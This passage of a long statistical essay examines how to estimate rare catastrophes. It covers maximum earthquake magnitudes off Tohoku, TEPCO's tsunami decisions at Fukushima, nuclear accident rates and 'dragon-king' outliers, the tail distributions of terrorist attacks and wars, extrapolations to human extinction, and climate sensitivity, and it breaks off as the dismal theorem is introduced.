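Kagan and Jackson repeated the calculation for 18 subduction zones, places where one plate slides beneath another. The exponents and corner magnitudes varied between zones by no more than chance could explain, so they concluded that any major zone could have a magnitude 9 earthquake. Pooling the zones effectively gave them a longer record, since a giant earthquake in Chile or Alaska becomes evidence about Japan. A distribution for all subduction zones, fitted before the Sumatra and Tohoku earthquakes, implies 5.2 earthquakes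 of magnitude 9 or more per century. The previous hundred years had five, but Kagan and Jackson call the close match a coincidence.

They conclude that the earthquake should not have been a surprise, and trace the evidence back to 1997, but the evidence was still weak then. Doubling any factor in the supply, such as the width of the fault zone, raises the corner magnitude by about 0.6. In 1997 Kagan had assumed a narrower zone and softer rock, and his estimate for subduction zones was about 8.6, with an error of 0.3. This cast serious doubt on a maximum of 7.7, but was hardly enough to make anyone plan for 9.1. Bird and Kagan's 2004 estimate of about 9.6 was a much better warning.

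Hirose, Maeda and Yoshida (2016), in *Maximum Magnitude of Subduction-Zone Earthquake around Eastern Japan*, object that the result depends on the coupling χ, which is very uncertain, and that a corner magnitude is not a maximum, since larger earthquakes can still occur. They assumed a coupling of 60% and tried two laws with a firm upper limit, which gave maximum magnitudes off Tohoku of 9.26 and 10.03. An earthquake of magnitude 10.03 would have 14 times the moment of one of 9.26, so plate motion does not determine the maximum precisely either. But both values are far above the hazard map's value.

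It is less clear how often such earthquakes happen. Kagan and Jackson estimate that an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more strikes off Tohoku every 300 to 400 years. But on one reading of the historical record, there was none between a great earthquake in 869 and the one in 2011. If such earthquakes strike independently, every 350 years on average, the chance of a gap as long as 1,142 years is only about 4%. Kagan and Jackson reply that historians judge the size of old earthquakes by their tsunamis, that a tsunami can be small for the earthquake's magnitude, and that an earthquake in 1611 may have been as large as the one in 2011.

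Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues (2014), in *The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan*, used only earthquake catalogs to estimate how likely a magnitude 9 earthquake was in Japan. A straight line fitted to the instrumental record for 2003–2012 predicts 82 earthquakes of magnitude 9 in 1,328 years, but the historical catalog for a period of that length contains one. They therefore took only the slope of the line from the instrumental record, took the rate from the 92 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more since 1901, and averaged over the uncertainty in both. They estimated a chance of about 20% that Japan would have a magnitude 9 earthquake in any 30 years. Instrumental data that ended 30 years before the Tohoku earthquake gave almost the same distribution.

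Zöller and colleagues agree that the earthquake was not a surprise, and that a catalog alone is not enough to determine the absolute maximum magnitude. But their estimate of 20% is probably too high. At that rate, Japan should have had about ten magnitude 9 earthquakes since 684, when the historical catalog begins. The early catalog is incomplete, but it is unlikely to be missing nine of them.

### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

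The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that the 1960 tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port. TEPCO was in effect following the old Dutch rule of building for the highest flood on record, and the record was only about a decade long.

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for simulating the tsunamis that known earthquakes would cause. TEPCO used it to raise the design height to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres. That year the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench from Sanriku, in the north, to Boso, near Tokyo. That stretch includes the sea off Fukushima, where the historical record had no such earthquake.

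The Jogan earthquake of 869 sent a tsunami far across the Sendai plain, north of the plant, and left a layer of sand there. In 2001 Minoura and colleagues estimated from the deposits that the earthquake had a magnitude of about 8.3, and suggested that three such tsunamis might have occurred in 3,000 years.

According to Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima*, one of TEPCO's own teams reported in 2007 that there was a 10% chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more within 50 years. Six metres was roughly the height the plant was designed to withstand. The chance works out to about 1 in 475 each year, some 20 times what Dutch law then allowed for the most important dikes.

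In 2008 TEPCO engineers followed the Headquarters' opinion and simulated a large earthquake, like the one off Sanriku in 1896, in the trench off Fukushima. They calculated that the water would reach 15.7 metres. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO's managers asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter further and did not raise the defences in the meantime. On 11 March 2011 the tsunami flooded the site to up to about 15 metres. It disabled the emergency generators and electrical equipment needed to cool reactors 1 to 3, and all three melted down.

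The Japanese parliament set up its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). IBTimes UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds* reported that the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "profoundly man-made" and wrote that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and found that the root cause was organizational rather than a matter of individual competence. Hiroshima Peace Media's *Commission investigating Fukushima concludes accident was “man-made” disaster* (2012) notes that TEPCO's in-house investigators had mostly blamed the size of the tsunami.

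Both accounts have some support. The earthquake surprised the makers of the hazard map in the strict sense, because their event space ended well below magnitude 9. It was also reasonable in 2008 to doubt a calculation for an earthquake that nobody had recorded off Fukushima. When TEPCO simulated the Jogan earthquake instead, the water reached about 9 metres, just short of the reactor buildings.

But TEPCO's engineers had calculated almost exactly that flood height, 15.7 metres, three years earlier. They had assumed a much smaller earthquake than the real one, so the flood could be foreseen without knowing that a magnitude 9 was possible. The managers wanted to settle whether the estimate was right before acting on it. A robust planner would have looked for cheap precautions in case it was, such as moving some generators uphill or fitting watertight doors. On this evidence, NAIIC's judgement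 is more convincing.

### Building an accident from its parts

The flood disabled many backup systems at once, the kind of failure nuclear engineers have found hardest to estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, on a history of American nuclear regulation, points out that the early industry's lack of disasters made estimation difficult, because plants that do not fail provide no failure rate. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts, who put the chance of the worst accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew or would ever know the exact probability.

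The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the team, which used event trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and how often it happens per year. The tree splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and another where it fails. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, both failures happen together once in 100,000 years. The core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that melt the core.

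A fault tree supplies the probability at each branch by working backward from the failure of a whole system to the combinations of stuck valves, failed pumps and human errors that could cause it. Those parts are common and fail often enough to leave a record, so the method replaces one long extrapolation with many short ones. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

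The multiplication is correct only if each probability accounts for the failures before it. Suppose a system has two pumps, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that 5% of the failures have a cause that disables every pump, such as a flood or a bad repair. Both pumps then fail together about once in 1,700 attempts, six times as often. If failures were independent, adding a third pump would reduce the chance of all three failing to one in a million, but with the common cause it is still about 1 in 2,000.

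Rasmussen's team knew about this problem, and the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* has an appendix on common failures. Where they lacked data, they used the geometric mean of two limits, one for complete independence and one for complete dependence. In the example, this would be 1 in 1,000, which is a sensible guess rather than a measurement. In March 1975, while the team was finishing the report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's cooling systems at once.

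The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later described how limited data had made the calculations uncertain, while the executive summary hid this uncertainty by presenting the low probabilities confidently. In 1977 the NRC set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. His committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC accepted its findings. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, defended the study against the committee's charge that it had greatly understated its error bounds. The article compared the estimates with experience from commercial and US Navy reactors and argued that the estimated chance of a core melt could not be too low. This was a bold claim, because by the rule of three, even 3,000 reactor-years without a core melt would only show that the yearly chance per reactor was below 1 in 1,000.

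### Counting accidents instead

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), count three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, a rate between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. The events are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and the three meltdowns at Fukushima, which count as one event in the lower total. They would have expected about one event at a design frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which they call conservative.

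Three accidents where about one was expected is weaker evidence of a higher rate than it looks. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least three accidents in that time is 8 to 19%. At the WASH-1400 rate it is only 1 to 4%, but that study dealt with American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. One wave caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting them separately would make the excess look much stronger and repeat the mistake about the pumps.

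*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports another answer from specialists in this kind of safety analysis. They say that the method is sound but that most applications cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. An analysis that leaves out tsunamis should not be expected to predict Fukushima. This defends the method, but a regulator or a town wants to know the chance of an accident from any cause, which such an analysis does not estimate.

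Wheatley and colleagues started from the accidents themselves. They searched news reports, company documents and published papers for events since 1946 that had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage, and found 174. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including cleanup, lost output and $6 million for each death. To limit the effect of small events missing from their list, they fitted the tail of the cost distribution only to events that cost more than $20 million.

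These costly accidents became rarer from the 1970s onward, then levelled off after Chernobyl at 2 to 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one a year worldwide. The median cost fell from $283 million for the 44 costly accidents before 1980 to $77 million for the 59 after it, but the later costs had a much heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.55. Fukushima, at $166 billion, accounts for close to 60% of the total cost of all 174 events.

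### Evidence for dragon-kings

Even this tail might be too light for the largest accidents. Sornette uses the term "dragon-king" for an extreme event that comes from a different distribution than smaller events because some extra mechanism has amplified it. In a reactor, that mechanism could be a cascade of failures that operators cannot stop. In Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, such cascades are a natural product of complex plants. If dragon-kings exist, a tail fitted to moderate accidents understates the risk of the worst ones, no matter how many moderate accidents are on record.

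Wheatley and colleagues tested whether the largest accidents form a separate cluster. They measured each accident's size as log10(20R), where R is the release in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. They had scores for 33 accidents, of which 15 were above 3.5. Eleven of these 15 scores fit an exponential distribution, which means the releases themselves fit a power law. The other four accidents, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the Soviet plant at Kyshtym, all score between 7.3 and 8.0. A model with a separate cluster for the largest accidents fitted better than a single exponential, with a p-value of 0.04. Under that model, each of the four had at least a 94% probability of belonging to the cluster.

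The result depends on very few events. Four of the 15 scores are 7.3 or higher. The single exponential that best fits all 15 would produce one or two that high on average, and four or more about 6% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.04 is also less reliable than it appears. Wheatley and colleagues chose a model with a cluster after seeing one in the plot. The standard theory they cite for their test also does not hold here, because the simpler model has no cluster, so the cluster's position and width have no meaning in it.

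The scores are open to question because Three Mile Island gets 7.9, almost the same as Chernobyl, although it cost $2.8 billion and Chernobyl $32 billion. Most of what escaped at Three Mile Island was noble gas, which disperses quickly and leaves little contamination. Removing that accident would leave three outliers among 14.

The evidence from costs is weaker still. Wheatley and colleagues tested whether the three most expensive accidents since 1980 were outliers and got p-values of around 0.1. The result barely changed as they moved the threshold, which they took as support, but every version of the test used the same three accidents. They also admitted that the largest costs seem to lie on a straight line. Their dragon-king model used a tail exponent of 0.4, estimated from five accidents with a standard error of 0.19. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*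 (2015) concludes from both costs and radiation that the largest accidents are dragon-kings, but concedes that the shape of the top 20 weakens its tests.

The choice of tail affects the forecast less than this dispute might suggest. The chance that a year's accidents will cost as much as Fukushima is 0.5 to 0.8% with the ordinary power law and 0.9 to 1.3% with the heavier tail. At 1.3%, there is an even chance of another accident on that scale within about 50 years. The 2017 version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* lengthened this period to 60 to 150 years, depending on the model, without counting any safety improvements since Fukushima.

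Those improvements are the main reason to doubt such a forecast. Every major accident has led to changes in reactors, so the record describes plants that no longer exist in the same form. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants introduced full-scale control-room simulators. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their clients learn from accidents, and that the severe tail persisted after the reforms that followed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This is a fair reply for the period up to 2011, but there is too little data since then to test it.

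A later working paper, *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, combines the two methods. It draws on a large database of accident precursors (smaller failures that could have led to something worse) and uses plant models to estimate how severe each might have become. It again finds a power law with a separate group of runaway events at the top. It attributes 95% of the risk to factors from outside the plant, the area where the safety specialists had admitted that most applications fell short.

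As with earthquakes, the average depends on the size of the largest possible accident, which neither method can estimate well. If Fukushima is the largest, Wheatley and colleagues estimate the average loss at about $1.5 billion a year. The average rises to $5.4 billion if an accident could be ten times as costly, and to about $20 billion if it could be 100 times as costly. Seismologists can roughly estimate the largest possible earthquake from plate motion, but no similar measurement exists for reactors. Wheatley and colleagues point out that New York and Zurich are both fairly close to a reactor. Insurers deal with this uncertainty by capping what they will pay, which leaves governments to cover the rest.

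## The frequency of large wars and terrorist attacks

Analysts estimating the chance of a very large war or terrorist attack have to rely on the record of past ones and assume that the future will resemble it. Engineers can estimate the probability of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and seismologists can check their estimates of how often very large earthquakes occur against the motion of tectonic plates, but nobody has a comparable model of how a border clash becomes a world war or a plot becomes a massacre.

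### A tail for terrorist attacks

The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as any other attack in the RAND-MIPT database of terrorism. The next deadliest, a coordinated truck bombing at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. The size of the gap makes the 2001 attack look like a fluke. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated how likely an attack that large had been, given the other 13,273 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007.

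They first removed the September 11 attack so that it could not raise its own estimated probability. Then they drew bootstrap samples from the remaining attacks. In each sample, they looked for the threshold above which a power law fitted best. They measured the largest gap between the fitted curve and the cumulative share of attacks for every candidate threshold, and kept the threshold for which this gap was smallest.

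Suppose n attacks in the sample lie above the threshold, and F is the fitted chance that one of them kills fewer than 2,749 people. The chance of at least one attack that large is then

p = 1 − F^(n+1)

where the extra one stands for the attack they had removed. Clauset and Woodard repeated this 10,000 times and averaged p. Like a predictive distribution, the average gives weight to the samples with unusually heavy tails.

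A simple calculation from the original data gives a similar result. The data include 994 attacks that killed ten or more people, and above ten deaths the tail exponent is about 1.4. (Clauset and Woodard report 2.4, the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one.) An attack that kills at least ten people then has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749, and 994 such attacks have a 32% chance of including at least one that deadly. Clauset and Woodard's full procedure gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18 to 67%. When they fixed the threshold at ten deaths, the estimate was 30% and the interval ran from 20 to 41%, so uncertainty about where the tail begins more than doubled the interval's width.

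The threshold matters because the power law does not fit small attacks. If the same law held down to attacks with one death, only 4% of attacks would kill ten or more people, but 7.5% did in the data. A model without a threshold therefore predicts too few large attacks, and gives an 18% chance of an attack the size of September 11.

Clauset and Woodard also fitted a lognormal and a stretched exponential. Both eventually fall off faster than any power law but can follow one closely over the range of the data. They could not distinguish the three curves with a likelihood test. The table gives the estimates for all three with the threshold at ten deaths, along with a forecast for 2012 to 2021.

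| Tail model | 1968–2007 (90% interval) | 2012–2021, 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

They did not average the three models, because an average could hide the disagreement and look more precise than it is. Other choices changed the estimate more. Data from a second source, the Global Terrorism Database, gave 53%, with an interval from 12 to 85%. For attacks in developed countries alone, the estimate was 3% when the algorithm chose the threshold and 23% when they set it at ten deaths.

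The main conclusion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" is that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. This holds up well, since it only requires the probability of at least one attack that large in the period studied to be clearly above 1%, the paper's cutoff for an unlikely event. The exact probability is much less certain. For attacks of all kinds, it could be 11% or more than 50%, depending on modeling choices that cannot be settled from the data.

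### What one decade can show

The forecast also depended on how many attacks would occur. Deadly attacks had increased twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard used three scenarios without predicting which would occur: a return to about 400 attacks a year, a continuation of the 2007 level of about 2,000, and a rise to 10,000.

No single attack from 2012 to 2021 killed as many as 2,749 people. The Islamic State's massacre of Iraqi cadets at Camp Speicher in June 2014 killed roughly 1,500, and the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, after the forecast period, killed about 1,200.

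The absence of such an event is weak evidence about the forecast. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of a decade without one was 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal, so this outcome favours the lognormal by only 1.5 to 1. It would take five such decades in a row to reject the power-law forecast at the 5% level, and fourteen to reject the lognormal one. At 10,000 attacks a year, the chances would have been 6% and 36%, and one such decade would favour the lognormal by 6 to 1. Scoring the forecast therefore requires counting the decade's attacks first.

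Counting smaller attacks, which are more frequent, would test the power law sooner. At 2,000 attacks a year, it implies about seven attacks in the decade that kill at least 500 people. A count far from seven would be evidence against this forecast even without another September 11, but a close match would not prove that the power law holds up to 2,749 deaths.

Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their method assumes a stationary process, which is unlikely to hold in the long term. Their estimates also depend on past policing, because the database contains only attacks that nobody prevented. Most of the debate about war is over whether the process is stationary, a question that gets less attention in research on terrorism.

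### The long peace

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, collected data on wars from 1820 to 1945. He concluded that their sizes follow a power law and that their starts follow a Poisson process. His model is stationary, meaning that a new war is equally likely to begin in any year and the distribution of war sizes does not change over time.

The years after 1945 seemed to break the pattern. In 1986 the historian John Gaddis called the absence of war between the great powers the "long peace". Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argued that violence of almost every kind had declined, and used the period since 1945 as the main evidence that war had. Pinker accepted the implication of Richardson's power law that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely, but not astronomically so.

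Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, objected that a few quiet decades are too short to show a decline. They assembled 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur independently at that rate, there is a 52% chance of sixty years without one. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll to today's world population, as Pinker had, the average gap was 35 years, which still leaves an 18% chance of sixty quiet years. They concluded that the data are evidence neither for nor against a change. Cirillo later wrote more strongly in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless.

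*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested Richardson's model on a cleaner record, the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, which counts battle deaths but not civilian deaths. A new war began every 1.9 years on average. The 51 wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53, which has an infinite mean. Under this model, the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War is 43% per century. Clauset described the work again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

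Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the starting years of the 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the sizes on record, and repeated this many times. A stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars appeared in 62% of the simulated histories.

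That percentage is higher than the chance of a quiet period in those particular years. If 24 large wars fell at random over the 181 years, five or fewer would fall in the last 64 about 10% of the time. But a fair test also has to include quiet stretches that might have begun in other years and attracted the same attention, because people began to discuss a long peace only when one seemed to have followed two world wars.

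Clauset then ran the simulation forward, assuming that large wars would continue at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years. That rate would need to last about another 100 years before the number of large wars fell below the number in 95% of the simulated histories. In a 2018 interview with Nautilus, he gave the range as 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, this would take only a few decades less.

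A test that needs a century to detect a change also cannot reliably show that there was none. Clauset accepts this, and says that his results rule out a dramatic shift but not a moderate one, partly because there have been few large wars.

### Looking for the year of change

Other statisticians searched the same 95 wars for a change-point, a year after which the distribution is different. One way is to try each year as a dividing line, fit one distribution to the earlier wars and another to the later ones, and pick the year where the two distributions improve most on the fit of a single one. Some year will always give the largest improvement, so the analyst also has to check how often an unchanging process would produce one as large.

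In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) identified 1950, the year the Korean War began, as the best candidate for a change in the size of wars between states. Later wars tended to be smaller. The year is uncertain. An earlier analysis by two of them, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, put the change at 1965. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that it might also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between the periods was clear in any case. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), using a method that allows several changes, also found a change at 1950, and another near 1910.

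Part of the disagreement comes from the Correlates of War database. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that the database includes an early war only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it leaves out the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars. These omissions make the nineteenth century look too peaceful, which hides any later decline.

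Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths each. Before 1951, such wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have been expected in the next 61 years, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000. There were 28 wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, compared with about 40 expected (p ≈ 0.03).

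The evidence for a decline is weaker for larger wars. For wars with more than about 8,000 deaths, the decline is no longer significant even at the 10% level. That is not good evidence that nothing changed, because Spagat and colleagues calculate that their test would usually miss a 30% slowdown among wars of above-median size. But their counts for the very largest wars show no decline. Using the low estimates of deaths, ten wars passed 100,000 battlefield deaths in the 151 years to 1950 and four did in the 61 years after, or about one every 15 years in both periods.

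Dividing deaths by world population makes the decline look stronger. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel had earlier repeated Clauset's test with battle deaths per 100,000 people and found a shift at 1950 on that measure only. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has risen so fast that the division nearly always produces a decline. Spagat and colleagues answer that people compare murder rates in the same way. In 2018, India had far more murders than El Salvador but was much safer. Both points are correct, because the rate measures a person's risk of dying in battle, while the count measures how often wars of a given size occur, which is what a forecast of very large wars needs.

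The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that war had not become less deadly. According to Spagat and colleagues, he fitted one power law to the wars up to 1945 and another to the later ones, found no significant difference between the slopes, and took this as a sign of continuity.

Such a comparison can miss a large change when there are so few wars. Suppose that 30 of Clauset's 51 tail wars came before a change and 21 after it. The test could easily miss a rise in the tail exponent from 0.53 to 0.83, which would cut the chance that a war above the threshold grows as large as the Second World War from 1.6% to less than 0.2%. Braumoeller's finding is a good reason not to rely on a decline, but it does not rule out a tenfold drop in the risk of the worst wars.

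Conventional wars have probably become less frequent since 1950, but there is not yet enough evidence to say the same of the largest ones. The long peace is therefore weak grounds for lowering an estimate of the chance of another world war. More data will come slowly and may weaken the evidence for a decline. The Project Mars dataset ends in 2011, and Spagat and colleagues were almost sure that the war in Ukraine already ranked in the top quarter of its wars by size. If four wars that large occurred between 2012 and 2031, the decline in top-quarter wars would no longer be statistically significant.

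### Extrapolating to human extinction

If a tail exponent of 0.53 held without limit, a war that killed everyone would eventually happen. Clauset extrapolated from his fitted line to a war with a billion battle deaths, 60 times as many as in the Second World War. He estimated a median wait of 1,339 years, with a 5% chance that such a war would occur in less than 400. He told Nautilus that nobody should treat this as a prediction. He used it to argue that the rules of war must have changed before the 1800s, because otherwise such a war should already have happened. However, world population only reached a billion in about 1800, so no earlier war could have killed that many people.

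The size of the population also puts a limit on the tail. Cirillo and Taleb, whose fit implies an exponent of about 0.63, build the limit in by changing the scale. If y is the number of deaths and H is the world population, they work with a quantity that is very nearly

z = −H·ln(1 − y/H)

For small wars, z is almost equal to y, but it grows to infinity as y approaches H. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to z and convert the result back into deaths, which gives a finite average. For conflicts that kill more than 145,000 people, with deaths scaled to the 2015 population, this average is 37 million deaths, about twice the recorded average. The recorded average is too low because it doesn't include the rare conflicts that would be larger than any so far.

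The limit makes the mean finite, but it does not solve the problem of estimating the risk of extinction. Without the limit, their fit implies that a conflict that kills more than 145,000 people has about a 1 in 550 chance of killing more than 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015. With the limit, such a conflict has the same chance of killing at least 63% of that population and zero chance of killing everyone. The record provides no basis for choosing between the two versions, because no conflict in it killed more than 19% of humanity.

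In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Vasco Grilo estimated the chance of extinction directly. He used the political scientist Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog to calculate the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. The highest share was just under 1%. He then fitted a power law to the worst years and extended it to 100%.

Grilo's result depends almost entirely on how many years he included. A fit to the worst 48% of years gives a yearly chance of about 0.012%, close to what the researcher Stephen Clare had estimated from Correlates of War data. Fitting only the years in which war killed at least 0.1% of people lowers the chance to about 0.001%. A fit to the worst 32 years gives 9 in a trillion. Grilo prefers this last estimate because the deadliest years should be the best guide to even deadlier ones, and he considers 32 years a large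 enough sample.

There are good reasons to distrust it. The worst years all fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, and Grilo names the Thirty Years' War as the contributing conflict. That war covers 31 calendar years, so most of his 32 data points may come from one war, with its deaths spread over many years with similar tolls. Points so close together in size produce a very steep line, with an implied tail exponent of more than 4. The ranking of these years also depends on a correction for missing records. Brecke had guessed, with heavy caveats, the share of deaths that his catalog captured in each century, and Grilo's correction multiplies the deaths of the 1630s by about 12. Without it, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

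Grilo says we should expect the tail to drop because deaths cannot exceed the population. But the drop he found begins at about 0.1% of the population, which is too far below that limit for the limit to explain it. With a tail exponent of 0.5, a limit at 100% would lower the chance of deaths passing 1% by a tenth at most.

He also fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years. The median estimate of the annual chance of extinction was zero, but the 95th percentile was about 5%. He rejects that figure because, at that rate, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. Survival can rule out estimates that high, but it doesn't help to choose between 0.01% a year and 9 in a trillion, because even at 0.01% the chance of surviving those 601 years is 94%.

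All these fits use wars fought with muskets as evidence about nuclear war. Cirillo and Taleb doubt that this is safe. They write that a war in ancient Italy could not reach Australia, whereas people now have the connections and technology to kill everyone. Nuclear weapons may also have deterred large wars, so the earlier record could overstate how often such wars begin and understate how bad they can get. A full nuclear war would then be a dragon-king, produced by a mechanism that smaller wars lack.

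Grilo replies that weapons improved throughout the period from 1400 to 2000 and the tail still fell steeply, so raising the estimate by many orders of magnitude would require extraordinary evidence. But only 55 of his 601 years came after the first use of a nuclear weapon. By the rule of three, 55 years without a nuclear catastrophe show only that its yearly chance was below about 5%.

In a separate estimate that does not rely on the tail, Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.5 in 10 billion. He reads the philosopher Toby Ord as assuming 5 in a million in *The Precipice* (2020), about 9,000 times as much. To narrow that gap, researchers would need to know how likely a nuclear war is and how many people would survive the famine after it, but earlier wars provide almost no data on either.

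## Climate sensitivity and planning when the distribution is in doubt

Climate scientists have more evidence to work with than anyone estimating the chance of a nuclear war. They can use physics, thermometer records and traces of past ice ages to estimate how much the Earth will warm, but they still find it hard to rule out very large warming. Their standard measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles and stays at that level.

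The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments, published its current assessment in 2021. Its best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3°C. The panel judged a value between 2.5 and 4°C likely, meaning a chance of at least 66%, and a value between 2 and 5°C very likely, meaning at least 90%. It had high confidence in the lower end of the wider range but only medium confidence in the upper end.

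### Why high values are hard to exclude

Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warming also melts ice, for example, and the darker water underneath absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. If each degree of warming leads to another f degrees through such feedbacks, the total is

S = 1.2/(1 − f)

When f is 0.6, S is 3°C. Raising f to 0.7 adds only 1°C, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases S from 6°C to 12°C.

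*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) describes a 2007 model by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. The model treats f as the sum of many independent feedbacks, so the uncertainty about f follows a normal curve. The chance that S exceeds a high value then falls only as 1/S, a tail exponent of 1. But the normal curve also gives some probability to an f of 1 or more, where the formula makes no sense, so the far end of this tail comes from the assumed curve rather than from measurements.

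The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made these high values central to the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he averaged the upper limits from 22 studies that the IPCC had cited in 2007. From this he estimated about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C. He then raised these temperatures to 10°C and 20°C to allow roughly for carbon that warming would release from thawing soils. He called the final numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

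William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered economic models of climate change, objected to the averaging. Nordhaus (2010) points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that studies that are at least partly independent should give a narrower range together than each gives alone. If one sample has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the average of their upper limits is more than 15 times as far from the mean as the limit from the pooled data. Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that most climate scientists see the studies as different models, not as samples from one model, and that even a 2% chance of a sensitivity above 6.4°C would disturb him. The IPCC's later range supports Nordhaus's view, because the panel combined several lines of evidence and left only about a 5% chance above 5°C, although that range does not include the carbon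 from thawing soils.

The shape of the tail matters as much as the range. In a 2011 lecture, *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman compared a power law with a normal curve. Both gave a 50% chance of a sensitivity above 3°C and a 15% chance of one above 4.5°C. The curves agree where most of the evidence lies, but the power law gave a 1.4% chance of a sensitivity above 10°C and the normal curve 7 in 10 million, a 20,000-fold difference.

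### The dismal theorem

Weitzman also argued that a planner who accounts for uncertainty ends up with a heavy-tailed distribution even when starting from a thin-tailed one. Let c be average consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, with today's level set to 1. Suppose y = ln c is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

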